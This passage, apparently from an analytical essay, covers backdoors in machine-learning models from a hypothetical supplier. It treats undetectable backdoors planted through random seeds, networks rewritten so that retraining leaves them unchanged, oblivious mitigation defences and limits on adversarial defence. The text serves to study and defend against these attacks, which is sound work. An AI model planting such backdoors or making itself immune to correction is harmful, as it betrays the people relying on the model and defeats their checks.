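If the bank can only submit inputs, the obstacle applies to every training method, because the signature backdoor works with all of them. If the bank can also read the weights, the obstacle applies only to methods that allow a white-box undetectable backdoor. The random-features network is a poor example of this, since outsiders can apparently fool even the honest version with perturbations no larger than the key holder needs. The obfuscated networks of 2024 are a better example, because a supplier can start from any robust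 network.

The 2022 paper claims that this reasoning covers any robust training method anyone may develop, but it covers only methods that allow an undetectable backdoor. Some methods rule out certain backdoors of this kind. They limit how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes, and anyone who reads the weights can verify the limit. A backdoor that overturned confident decisions within the verified radius would fail this check, so it could not be white-box undetectable.

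The bank could instead ask Snoogle to prove that it ran an agreed training method. Cryptographers have techniques for such proofs. But Snoogle can plant the random-features backdoor while using the agreed method and data, by changing only the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those numbers too. The bank could supply them, Snoogle could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training. The proof is also little use to a bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise, because the two have no agreed method to check.

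Such a proof shows that the bank has the model that honest training would have produced, including any natural adversarial examples. The guarantee is comparative, so the bank still has to find out how robust honestly trained models are.

Another option is to alter the model without certifying it, for example with a few more rounds of training on the bank's own data, but that training may do nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. Changing any single weight of the rewritten network leaves its output the same, so the gradient, which measures the effect of changing each weight separately, is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a random-features backdoor could survive further training.

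Smoothing limits the effect of small changes to the input, whoever built the model, but it doesn't make the answer right. Suppose Snoogle wants to harm one customer and makes the model refuse every application that resembles hers. The model also refuses the noisy copies of her application, so averaging doesn't change the decision. The bank's accuracy check misses the problem because so few applications resemble hers.

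### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that protects this customer too. The paper defines a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate enough on average. The defence queries the suspect model far from the input in question, at points the supplier cannot predict.

Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of the fields, and the model is nearly right on all but a small share ε of inputs. To score an application x\*, the bank picks two random points on a line through x\*, gets the model's score for each, and extrapolates linearly from those scores to x\*. It draws the points so that each one, on its own, is a uniformly random input. Each score then has at most an ε chance of being corrupted, so both scores are nearly right at least 1 − 2ε of the time.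 The bank repeats this several times and takes the median result.

This procedure is a local mitigator, which returns a clean answer for one input, whereas a global mitigator returns a new model. Neither needs access to the suspect model's weights.

The security condition compares the result with a canonical distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. This distribution may depend on the data but not on the suspect model. For every suspect model with an average loss of at most ε₀, the mitigator must meet two requirements:

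- **Security.** Its output is distributed almost exactly like a draw from the canonical distribution.
- **Accuracy.** Its output has an average loss of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "almost exactly" means that even a test with unlimited time has a negligible chance of telling the two distributions apart. The local mitigators satisfy a weaker version, in which the score at every input is within a fixed distance δ of the canonical score, except with negligible probability.

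The canonical distribution does not depend on the suspect model, so the result is almost the same whether the supplier is honest or malicious. Under the strict version, Snoogle can learn almost nothing about the cleaned model from its key that it could not have learned from the data.

The table lists the resources needed for three families of correct labels, omitting constants in the numbers of samples and queries. The number of coordinates is n, and the security parameter is s.

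| Correct labels are close to | Type | Labelled samples | Queries to the suspect model | Error after cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sum of parities, each with weight at least τ | Global | (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Any ε₁ above ε₀ |
| A linear function | Local | None | s | Up to 20n times larger |
| A polynomial of degree d | Local | None | ds | Up to about (nd²)^d times larger |

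The first row concerns strings of bits written as −1 or 1. The parity of a set of bits is their product, and every function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities. The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights in the suspect model. It then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled data. An accurate suspect model can shift each weight by at most τ/3, which is too little to hide a parity or add a false one. Every accurate suspect model therefore leads to the same list of parities, and the new weights come only from the data.

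These guarantees require very accurate models. For a decision tree that asks three yes-or-no questions, τ is 1/4, and the theorem for two labels applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most one input in 2,304. For a linear score with 100 fields, the suspect model has to be accurate to 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee a cleaned score within 0.1, and the supplier still controls the result within that margin. Another version, which requires the noise in the true labels to be harmless, uses labelled samples to reduce the growth in error to about n^0.9 and to ensure that the cleaned score is right on average at every input.

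All the results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all strings of bits or over a convex region, and photographs are not spread this way. Some assumption about structure is unavoidable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that if labels follow no pattern, a mitigator has no advantage over learning from scratch, because a learner could do as well by replacing the mitigator's queries with a similar number of labelled samples. When there is structure, a mitigator can need far less data. For example, learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n samples, while the basic local mitigator needs none.

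The guarantee combines an absolute limit on average loss with a comparative security condition. When the true rule is linear and the noise is harmless, the canonical model is the true rule, so closeness to it limits the error at every input, including those Snoogle chooses. In general, though, the definition limits average loss but not robust loss, so the cleaned model can still have a canonical model's natural adversarial examples.

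### When no defence can succeed

A defender can also flag suspicious inputs instead of repairing the model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sets an absolute standard for this. If the model's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most ε, it may err on at most a fraction 7ε of any batch an attacker sends, unless the defender flags the batch. For a model with 1% error, the limit is 7%. The attacker may send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones, and the defender must not flag ordinary batches.

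In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with much less computation or a single attack that beats all defenders with much less computation. "Much less" means below roughly the square root of the larger computation budget, so a party with a trillion units faces opponents with less than about a million. If the attack exists, it is unfair to blame a developer with the smaller budget for failing to stop it.

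The guarantees behind this result are weak, however, and a bank would be unlikely to accept the defence as protection. In one setting, the attack makes every such defender err on at least 21% of the attack's inputs. The alternative is a defence that either errs on at most 54% of an attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs from the usual rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers for which neither the attack nor a defence with a fixed model exists, when the gap in resources is somewhat less than quadratic. The defender can still succeed by doing more computation after the inputs arrive. This result relies on cryptographic assumptions. Whether developers can meet a standard may therefore depend on whether it applies to the model alone or to the whole system around it.

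### The customer and the developer

The strongest reason for an absolute standard is that an error matters to the person affected, however other models perform. If an attacker alters a customer's application and the bank wrongly refuses it, the customer is harmed even if the best available model would have made the same mistake. A developer also cannot meet an absolute limit by choosing a weak baseline, such as the class with only two constant models.

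A developer can reply that nobody should have to meet a standard that no model meets. In the example of the applicants on 29,900 and 30,100, a limit of 0.1 on robust loss would rule out every model. It would also give developers no reason to prefer a model with a loss of 0.5 to one with a loss of 0.9, whereas a comparison would reward the lower loss. A comparison can also separate what a supplier has added from what was already there, as Definition 4.7 is meant to do for Snoogle's sales.

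Publishing the baseline along with the comparison answers part of both complaints. Consider two invented models for different tasks:

| Model | Robust loss | Lowest possible robust loss | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A comparative standard with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept A and reject B, although an attacker can fool A on 41% of inputs. An absolute limit of 0.10 would reject A and accept B. With all three numbers, the bank can see that A's developer has little left to improve, and that the bank should perhaps not automate A's task at all. It can also see that B is much safer to use, though its developer could do better. Similarly, a claim that purchases do not help attackers is of little use to a bank that does not know how often outsiders succeed without them.

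Nobody knows the exact lowest possible loss. On RobustBench's best-known CIFAR-10 list, the average model fails on about 47% of photographs under attack, about 20 points more than the best model known so far. But overlapping classes do not rule out a loss of zero on the collected photographs, so the average model could be as much as 47 points behind the best possible one. A developer who reports only the 20-point gap makes the model look closer to the limit than anyone has shown it to be.
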